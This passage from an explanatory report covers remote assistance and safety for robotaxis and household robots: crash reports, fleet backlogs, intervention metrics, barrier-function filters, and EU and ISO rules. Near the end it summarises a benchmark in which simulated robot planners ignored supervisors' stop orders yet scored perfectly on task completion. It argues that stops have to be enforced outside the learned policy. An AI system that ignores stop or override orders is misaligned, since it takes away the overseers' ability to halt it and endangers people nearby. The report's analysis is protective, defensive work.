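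These crashes don't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over. Five crashes would be terrible in 50 takeovers but might be acceptable in 50,000. The crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's point that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision is true by definition. The comparison with Waymo is also limited, because a company that doesn't drive its cars remotely can't have a crash under remote driving, and bad remote advice may lead to a violation, like passing the school bus, that never appears in a crash report.

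Still, the crashes show that a remote operator isn't necessarily a safer driver than the software that got stuck. Operators take over in the most awkward places and have to judge kerbs and slopes from video. The speed limit reduces the damage, but driving is still dangerous because at 9 miles an hour a car travels about 5 metres in the 1.25 seconds allowed earlier for network delay and a quick human reaction.

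Tesla may come to depend more on remote driving with its Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a police officer can't simply get in and move it if it is blocking a street.

### The San Francisco power cut

Pooling remote staff keeps waits short as long as the machines need help at different times. Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed help at the same time on 20 December 2025, when a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers put out traffic lights across the city. The cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

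The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually cope with a dark signal, but they don't show how many cars got stuck or for how long.

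Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If the rate triples to 210, the queue grows by 70 every minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. In that time, a car that needed only ten seconds to cross blocks its lane for several changes of a normal traffic light.

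A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when remote staff answer each car's request separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the failure shows why regulators need rules for remote assistance.

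Waymo responded with a software update that helps cars recognise a large power cut, act more decisively and pull over without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025). The update deals with the cause of that surge, but other events can still strand many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a San Francisco park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Stopping is therefore only a temporary fallback, because a stopped car uses up its battery and may block the road. San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi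 rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

A company can also prevent a surge by running fewer vehicles. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and later paused its Bay Area service. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The same approach would suit warehouse or household robots, provided each one can stop work without leaving something dangerous half done.

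### Why intervention rates are hard to compare

The obvious measure of a machine's independence is how often people help it. All seven companies refused to give Markey this figure. Waymo said only that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen materially over time, and treated the details as a trade secret. May Mobility said its rate changes continually and that publishing it without a standard definition could mislead people.

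May Mobility is right about definitions, although commercial secrecy is also convenient for the companies. A fleet might send 100 requests over a certain distance. If the cars resolve 80 before anyone replies, agents answer the other 20, and five of those answers change what a car does, the company could truthfully report 100, 20 or five interventions, depending on its definition. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Tesla's takeovers belong in a separate count, because a remote person drives the car.

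A company's rate also depends on where it drives. Waymo operated in six US cities in February 2026 and in 15 by August. In August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. Waymo's rate could rise because the cities are harder to drive in, even while its software improves. A company could also lower its rate by avoiding difficult streets.

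There is even less comparable data on robots that handle objects. Physical Intelligence reports that better pretraining halved the interventions per load of laundry, but this is the company's own count and shows a trend for only one kind of robot. Wu and colleagues studied how people rescue a robot arm in automated laboratories. They staged the faults themselves, so their study can't show how often faults occur, but it is more useful for estimating how long a rescue takes. Operators tended to finish sooner when separate keys tilted the gripper than when one knob controlled every movement.

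Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, publishes a success rate instead. It claims that pretraining on human video raised its robot's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent. According to Token Runner, if a person has to step in for safety, Figure stops the attempt and counts it as a failure. This keeps rescued attempts from being counted as successes, but it could also make the operator hesitate to step in.

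A company may prefer fewer interventions even when that makes its machines less safe, because each intervention takes staff time and weakens the claim that the machine is autonomous. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 ambiguous scenes. A remote operator handles the hardest 200 and is wrong 1 percent of the time. The software handles the other 800 alone and is wrong 0.25 percent of the time, so there are four errors in all. The company then changes the software so that the operator handles only 50 of the 200. If the software is wrong in 4 percent of the 150 scenes it takes over, interventions fall by three quarters but total errors more than double, to about 8.5.

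These numbers are invented, and a real update could reduce both requests and errors. Waymo's changes after the power cut may have done so by letting its cars cross dark junctions correctly without requesting help. But an intervention rate can fall either because a car has become more capable or because it guesses more often. To show which happened, a company would also have to publish what went wrong when its machines didn't request help, and how often the people who answered requests were mistaken.

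### Who is steering, and who answers for it?

Robot videos often leave out who is in control. Token Runner tried to check ten videos from six makers in October 2026 and found none that indicated when a person was controlling the robot. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and one from AgiBot was partly labelled. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, had no statement about whether the robot was autonomous or human-controlled, and Token Runner couldn't check the one from 1X.

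The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean that someone was steering. According to Børnich, on-screen text marked the autonomous actions in 1X's launch video. But viewers can't tell a trained policy from a skilled operator by watching, and a buyer who mistakes one for the other will misjudge both the robot's abilities and how often a stranger will look around their home. The same problem arose in a hand demonstration, where engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements, according to a WIRED interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

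About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence and are trained in local US road rules, but they don't need a US licence. Markey's office objects to this and to the longer network delay. An extra tenth of a second each way matters little for Waymo, because an agent takes several seconds to answer and the car keeps driving itself. A possible lack of local knowledge is a better reason for concern, since agents help to interpret signs, road layouts and other drivers.

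The delay would matter more for a robot that someone steers directly. At 250 milliseconds each way, an operator would wait about half a second to see the result of each movement.

Distance also makes privacy harder to enforce. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists privacy and national security among Markey's concerns about overseas staff. A robotaxi mostly films public streets, but a home robot can film medicine on a bedside table or a child getting dressed. The buyer may have accepted this, but a visiting friend or a cleaner probably hasn't. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and Zoox keeps riders' personal information from its remote staff. A household robot company would need at least as much protection, because its operators can also open cupboards.

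When something goes wrong, the first problem is establishing who was in control. Tesla reported all five remote-driving crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", according to Motorhead. In two of the reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written account showed that a person had been driving. Tesla kept those accounts confidential until May 2026, so anyone counting crashes from the public data before then could have blamed the software for an operator's mistake.

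Advice creates a different problem, because several parties can contribute to a mistake. If an agent gives a wrong answer and the car acts on it, the agent made the mistake, the software accepted it, and the company decided what to ask and how much of the scene to show. Outside contractors also help supervise Waymo's agents in the Philippines. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This may be sensible, but it won't help if the picture was unclear or the question badly worded. Aurora says its investigations of human error can also lead to changes in its tools and procedures.

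With NEO, the owner might also be responsible for an accident. The robot's software, a 1X employee or the owner with a headset could be in control when it knocks over a lamp, and control could pass from one to another just before that. To determine who was responsible, an investigator would need a record of who was in control at each moment, what they could see, what they commanded and how late the command arrived. In a home, keeping that record would also mean recording the family. Waymo, Tesla and Aurora all say they log their remote sessions, but they keep the logs themselves.

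## What has to protect people when neither the policy nor the operator reacts?

A record of who was in control helps after an accident but can't stop a moving arm. A remote operator is too slow for hazards that develop in less than about three seconds, and the failure detectors tested so far miss many failures. Factories have long protected people from robots with simple systems that work the same way regardless of the program moving the arm.

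### Limits and stops

An emergency stop is a button that a person presses. A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a sensor, such as a laser scanner, detects someone in the wrong place. An enabling switch lets the arm move only while a person keeps it pressed. Other functions limit the robot's speed or force, or keep it a minimum distance from people.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets a default reliability for each safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition sets performance level d for protective stops and for the function that limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres a second. This level means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The emergency stop needs only level c, which means fewer than three.

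It would be very hard to show that a learned policy is this reliable. A policy that fails once in 1,000 one-minute tasks fails about every 17 hours of operation, though most of those failures hurt nobody. By the calculation used for the eight gallbladders, showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one. A hundred robots working day and night would need more than three years, and the testing would have to start again if the policy were retrained. Engineers avoid this problem by building protective functions from simple, often duplicated parts whose failure rates they can calculate.

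The lower level for emergency stops makes sense because they are the last resort. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, describes them as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a company can't use a remote operator's emergency stop as the main protection for people near a robot.

Separation monitoring stops the robot while there is still room to do so. Leaving out safety margins, the distance needed is

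S = w(t_r + t_b) + v t_r + v²/(2a)

where w is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, t_r is the time before braking starts, t_b is the braking time and a is the deceleration. Suppose a robot hand moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes 0.25 seconds. Machine-safety standards usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If a sensor triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds, S is about 0.67 metres. With the 1.25 seconds allowed earlier for a network and a quick operator, it is about 3.1 metres.

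Even 0.67 metres is too much in a kitchen where someone is working beside the robot, so the robot has to make contact harmless by limiting force. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 distinguishes contact that pushes a person away from contact that clamps a hand or arm. It sets limits on force, which matter most for broad surfaces, and on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges.

These limits are harder to apply to a robot running a general manipulation policy, because it may hold a sponge one minute and a knife the next. A push that is harmless with the sponge could cause a serious wound with the knife. The limits must either assume the most dangerous object the robot could pick up or rely on a separate system to identify what it is holding. That system would need to be as reliable as the limits themselves.

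### A filter between the policy and the motors

A protective stop interrupts the work. A safety filter instead checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes it only if it is unsafe. One common type uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the robot's situation x is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter accepts a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

The left side is how fast h would change under that command, and γ is a positive constant. When h is large, the robot is allowed to approach danger quickly. As h nears zero, the robot has to slow its approach, and at zero it must not get any closer. If the inequality always holds, h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

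Suppose a robot hand moves straight towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them, and let 0.3 metres be the closest permitted distance. Then h = d − 0.3. If the hand approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the rule becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.3)

With γ = 2 per second, the filter leaves a commanded approach speed of 0.5 metres a second unchanged until the hand is 0.55 metres away. It limits the speed to 0.2 metres a second at 0.4 metres and allows no further approach at 0.3 metres. In more complicated cases, the filter searches for the safe command closest to the policy's.

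γ must be small enough for the hand to stop in time. With γ = 10, the hand could keep moving at 0.5 metres a second until it was 0.35 metres away. It would then need about 6 centimetres to stop but have only 5. The governor in IL-ACT, the excavator controller, avoids this by calculating stopping distance directly.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.3) − w. With w = 1.6 metres a second and γ = 2, the hand has to stop when the person is 1.1 metres away and back off as they come closer. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, no available command satisfies the inequality, so the robot has to stop and rely on its force limits.

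The guarantee also depends on d being right. A filter that doesn't detect a child behind the arm will pass a command that hits the child. The guarantee covers only the dangers engineers have written into h, such as getting too close, so it doesn't stop the robot from handing someone bleach in a drinking glass. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with learned control, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend combining checks on the meaning of an instruction with checks on physical limits, because an instruction that sounds harmless can still lead to a dangerous movement.

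Filtering can also cause a cloned policy to fail at its task, even as it prevents a collision. The policy's demonstrations probably contain no examples of a hand slowing down for no visible reason, and its queued commands may depend on the hand having already arrived.

### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a bench can usually just stop, but a gripper that loses power may drop what it holds, and locked brakes can keep someone's hand trapped. Other machines need a fallback that does more than stop them.

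| Machine | Danger if power simply goes off | Possible fallback state | What must still work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed arm | Dropped object, trapped hand | Stationary, still gripping, with a way to free a person | Brakes, gripper, manual release |
| Walking robot | Falls on someone | Sitting or kneeling, then power off | Balance control, legs, battery |
| Excavator with a full bucket | Load sinks or hangs over people | Bucket resting on clear ground | Hydraulics, detection of people |
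| Surgical instrument | Keeps pulling on tissue | Tension released, instrument still | Force control, staff beside the patient |

Walking robots are the hardest case for conventional safety engineering. A walking robot has to keep its balance to sit down safely, so its balance controller becomes part of the safety system. On many humanoids that controller is a neural network, which again raises the problem of proving that it is reliable. A robot with a low, wheeled base that can't tip over avoids this problem.

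The European Union's regulation allows for such machines. An emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it may trigger protective movements such as lowering a load. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation also forbids machines from dropping what they hold when their power or network fails.

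### When the link drops

A robot under remote control needs a rule for what to do when commands stop arriving. *Prompt2Auto* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the most ambitious option, letting the robot finish the job by itself.

As a simplified form of remote surgery, researchers had an operator at a console steer a robot arm to draw a treble clef on a whiteboard while watching through a surgical endoscope. They trained a model on that single drawing. The operator then began a second treble clef beside the first, and the researchers cut the network connection partway through. The arm completed the drawing, although the second clef differed from the first in size and angle.

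The model can do this because it records each point as a distance and an angle from the start of the drawing. It learns how these values change from one moment to the next. It adjusts for size by comparing the distances in the unfinished drawing with those in the demonstration. It then predicts the next point, adds it to the drawing and repeats.

The experiment shows that one demonstration can be enough to continue a familiar path, but it provides little evidence about safety. Yang and colleagues report no success rate for link failures, and a pen on a flat board can't injure anyone. They acknowledge that the method has difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of contact, which includes most surgery. The rule for ending the movement is also a concern. The arm stops only when the model is uncertain and the pen is near the expected end point, so if the prediction goes badly wrong far from that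 point, the arm keeps moving even when the model is uncertain. They suggest using uncertainty to block unsafe actions in future versions.

Stopping is the better default if the operator was correcting the policy or doing a chore the policy had never learned, as long as the robot can hold still safely.

Finishing makes more sense when a half-done action is dangerous. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should probably put it down, and closing a surgical clip that is already around an artery may be safer than leaving it half closed. Even then, the robot needs to finish only the movement that brings it to a fallback state, not the whole task.

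Restoring the link is dangerous too, because old commands may arrive in a burst. The robot should discard them and wait until the operator has lined up the controls and deliberately restarted it.

### Why the stop has to run outside the policy

A policy trained to stop when it receives the word "stop" could still fail to do so in an unfamiliar kitchen, because obeying is a learned behaviour like any other. If the policy produces 50 commands at a time, it may also have a second of movement queued when the order arrives. A separate controller can discard the queue and brake, whatever the policy outputs. It can also stop the robot if the policy's computer freezes and no longer sends its regular signal.

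*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how four simplified robot planning programs responded to human orders in a simulated home. In 25 scenarios, a supervisor interrupted the task with an order to stop, change the rules or end a sequence of actions.

| Program | Detected the order | Complied | Finished the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses actions likely to work | 0% | 0% | 100% |
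| Pursues task success only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Writes its own control code | 56% | 40% | 92% |
| Has a separate rule checker | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The first two programs could not detect an order, so their scores follow from their design. The table is more useful as a warning about success rates. The two programs that ignored every order finished every task, while the one that always complied finished about half. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would wrongly rank the compliant program below the other two.

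Some of the benchmark's other measures have the same weakness. The two programs that never responded scored zero for response delay, the best possible result, and all four programs scored 100 percent for "override integrity". The simulation also doesn't measure how far an arm moves after the order, which is what matters to someone standing next to it. A program that misses 11 percent of orders could still get a perfect score in 25 trials.

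The four programs performed almost the same on the recovery tests. In 25 scenarios with faults such as a failed grasp or a blocked path, all four scored 100 percent for containing the problem and calling for help appropriately, but they finished only 44 to 48 percent of tasks. Qin and colleagues conclude that the scenarios made recovery too easy and propose harder ones with several linked faults.

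The limits should also apply to the remote operator, because operators make mistakes too, as Tesla's remote drivers did. A speed cap or a barrier function that checks every command protects people whether the mistake is the operator's or the policy's.

### Who may take control, and what the log should show

A link that lets an operator take over a robot could let an intruder do the same. The robot therefore has to verify who is sending commands, whether that person may control this robot now, and whether the commands are recent and unaltered. Encrypting the video keeps outsiders from watching it. Since passwords leak and employees can misuse their access, the robot's own limits should apply even after a successful login.

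Anyone standing beside a robot should be able to stop it without logging in, but restarting it, raising its speed limit or taking over its arms should require authorisation. False stops are still a risk when the robot is holding a load or blocking a road, which is another reason to design the fallback state carefully.

Only one party should be able to move the robot at a time. Otherwise, the policy, a company employee and the owner of a home robot like NEO could send it conflicting commands. The European Union's regulation requires that using one control position locks out the others, except for stop controls.

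A handover log should record who was in control, what they saw, what they commanded, the policy version and any command that a filter changed. Without a record of the filter's changes, an investigator could blame an operator for a movement that the filter had altered. The robot should store a copy itself, because a log kept only at the other end of the link would have a gap when the connection failed.

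### The rules in December 2026

ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1, on the robots themselves, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists new clauses on cybersecurity, remote control and keeping control at a single point. Since September 2026, manufacturers that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the matching legal requirements in Europe. That presumption comes from the old Machinery Directive, however, which the new regulation replaces in January.

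The standard suits a robot whose job is known, because Part 2 has the designer of the complete installation assess the tools, workpieces and movements in advance. Such an assessment is difficult when a policy takes new instructions and picks up unfamiliar objects. Part 2 excludes medical, military and underwater uses (ISO, 2025), and the standard doesn't cover home robots because they aren't industrial robots. Part 1 leaves out the hazards of arms that travel on driverless industrial trucks (ISO, 2025).

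Walking robots need separate rules, and ISO is developing a standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until it is finished, each manufacturer has to make its own case for how its robot stops safely and what a person nearby or at a distance must be able to do.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is broader and legally binding. Stop controls must take priority over start controls, and a lost connection must not create a hazard. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks and human errors. Neither operators nor a machine that is still learning may change the safety settings in a way that creates danger. Manufacturers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to reconcile with asking one person to watch a reliable robot all day.

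The regulation adds a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, describes it as a way for a supervisor to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. This could apply to a driverless excavator, but not to an arm fixed to a bench, which isn't mobile machinery.

Some of the regulation's strictest requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which it doesn't define, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term seems to cover a policy that trains on every correction, but it is less clear whether it covers one that was trained once and then frozen. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, which is easy to check for a robot that stacks boxes and much harder for one told to "clean up the kitchen".

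A machine-learning component that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, faces stricter approval procedures. A policy that only moves dishes does not become such a component just because it uses machine learning. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep safety functions outside the policy. The same distinction also limits the required logs. Manufacturers must keep records of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. The one-year requirement doesn't clearly cover the policy's decision to reach for a cup. Both sets of records exist only to prove compliance to authorities, so these provisions give an injured visitor no right to see them.

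Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, override it, and stop it in a safe state. It doesn't set a maximum response time or a maximum number of robots per person, so a stop button could satisfy part of the article and still be too slow to prevent a collision.

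*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's detailed requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP expects manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Unless the Commission acts early, the new machinery rules will apply for about 18 months without the added requirements. Medical devices remain directly covered by the AI Act, so Article 14 is due to apply to high-risk AI in surgical robots from August 2028.

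It remains uncertain which manipulation policies will count as high-risk. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as a component that is meant to reduce risk or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory passage adds that software meant only for automation or convenience has no safety function. A policy for unloading a dishwasher is meant for convenience, but the robot running it could still hit someone, so manufacturers and regulators may disagree about how to classify it.

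Rules for remote vehicle operation are more specific about the remote operator. California requires driverless cars to have a two-way link to one. Since December 2025, Germany has allowed people to drive cars from a control station outside the vehicle on a trial basis. Such rules can treat a controlled stop as the usual response to a lost link, but they offer little guidance for a robot that loses contact with its operator while holding a pan of hot oil.
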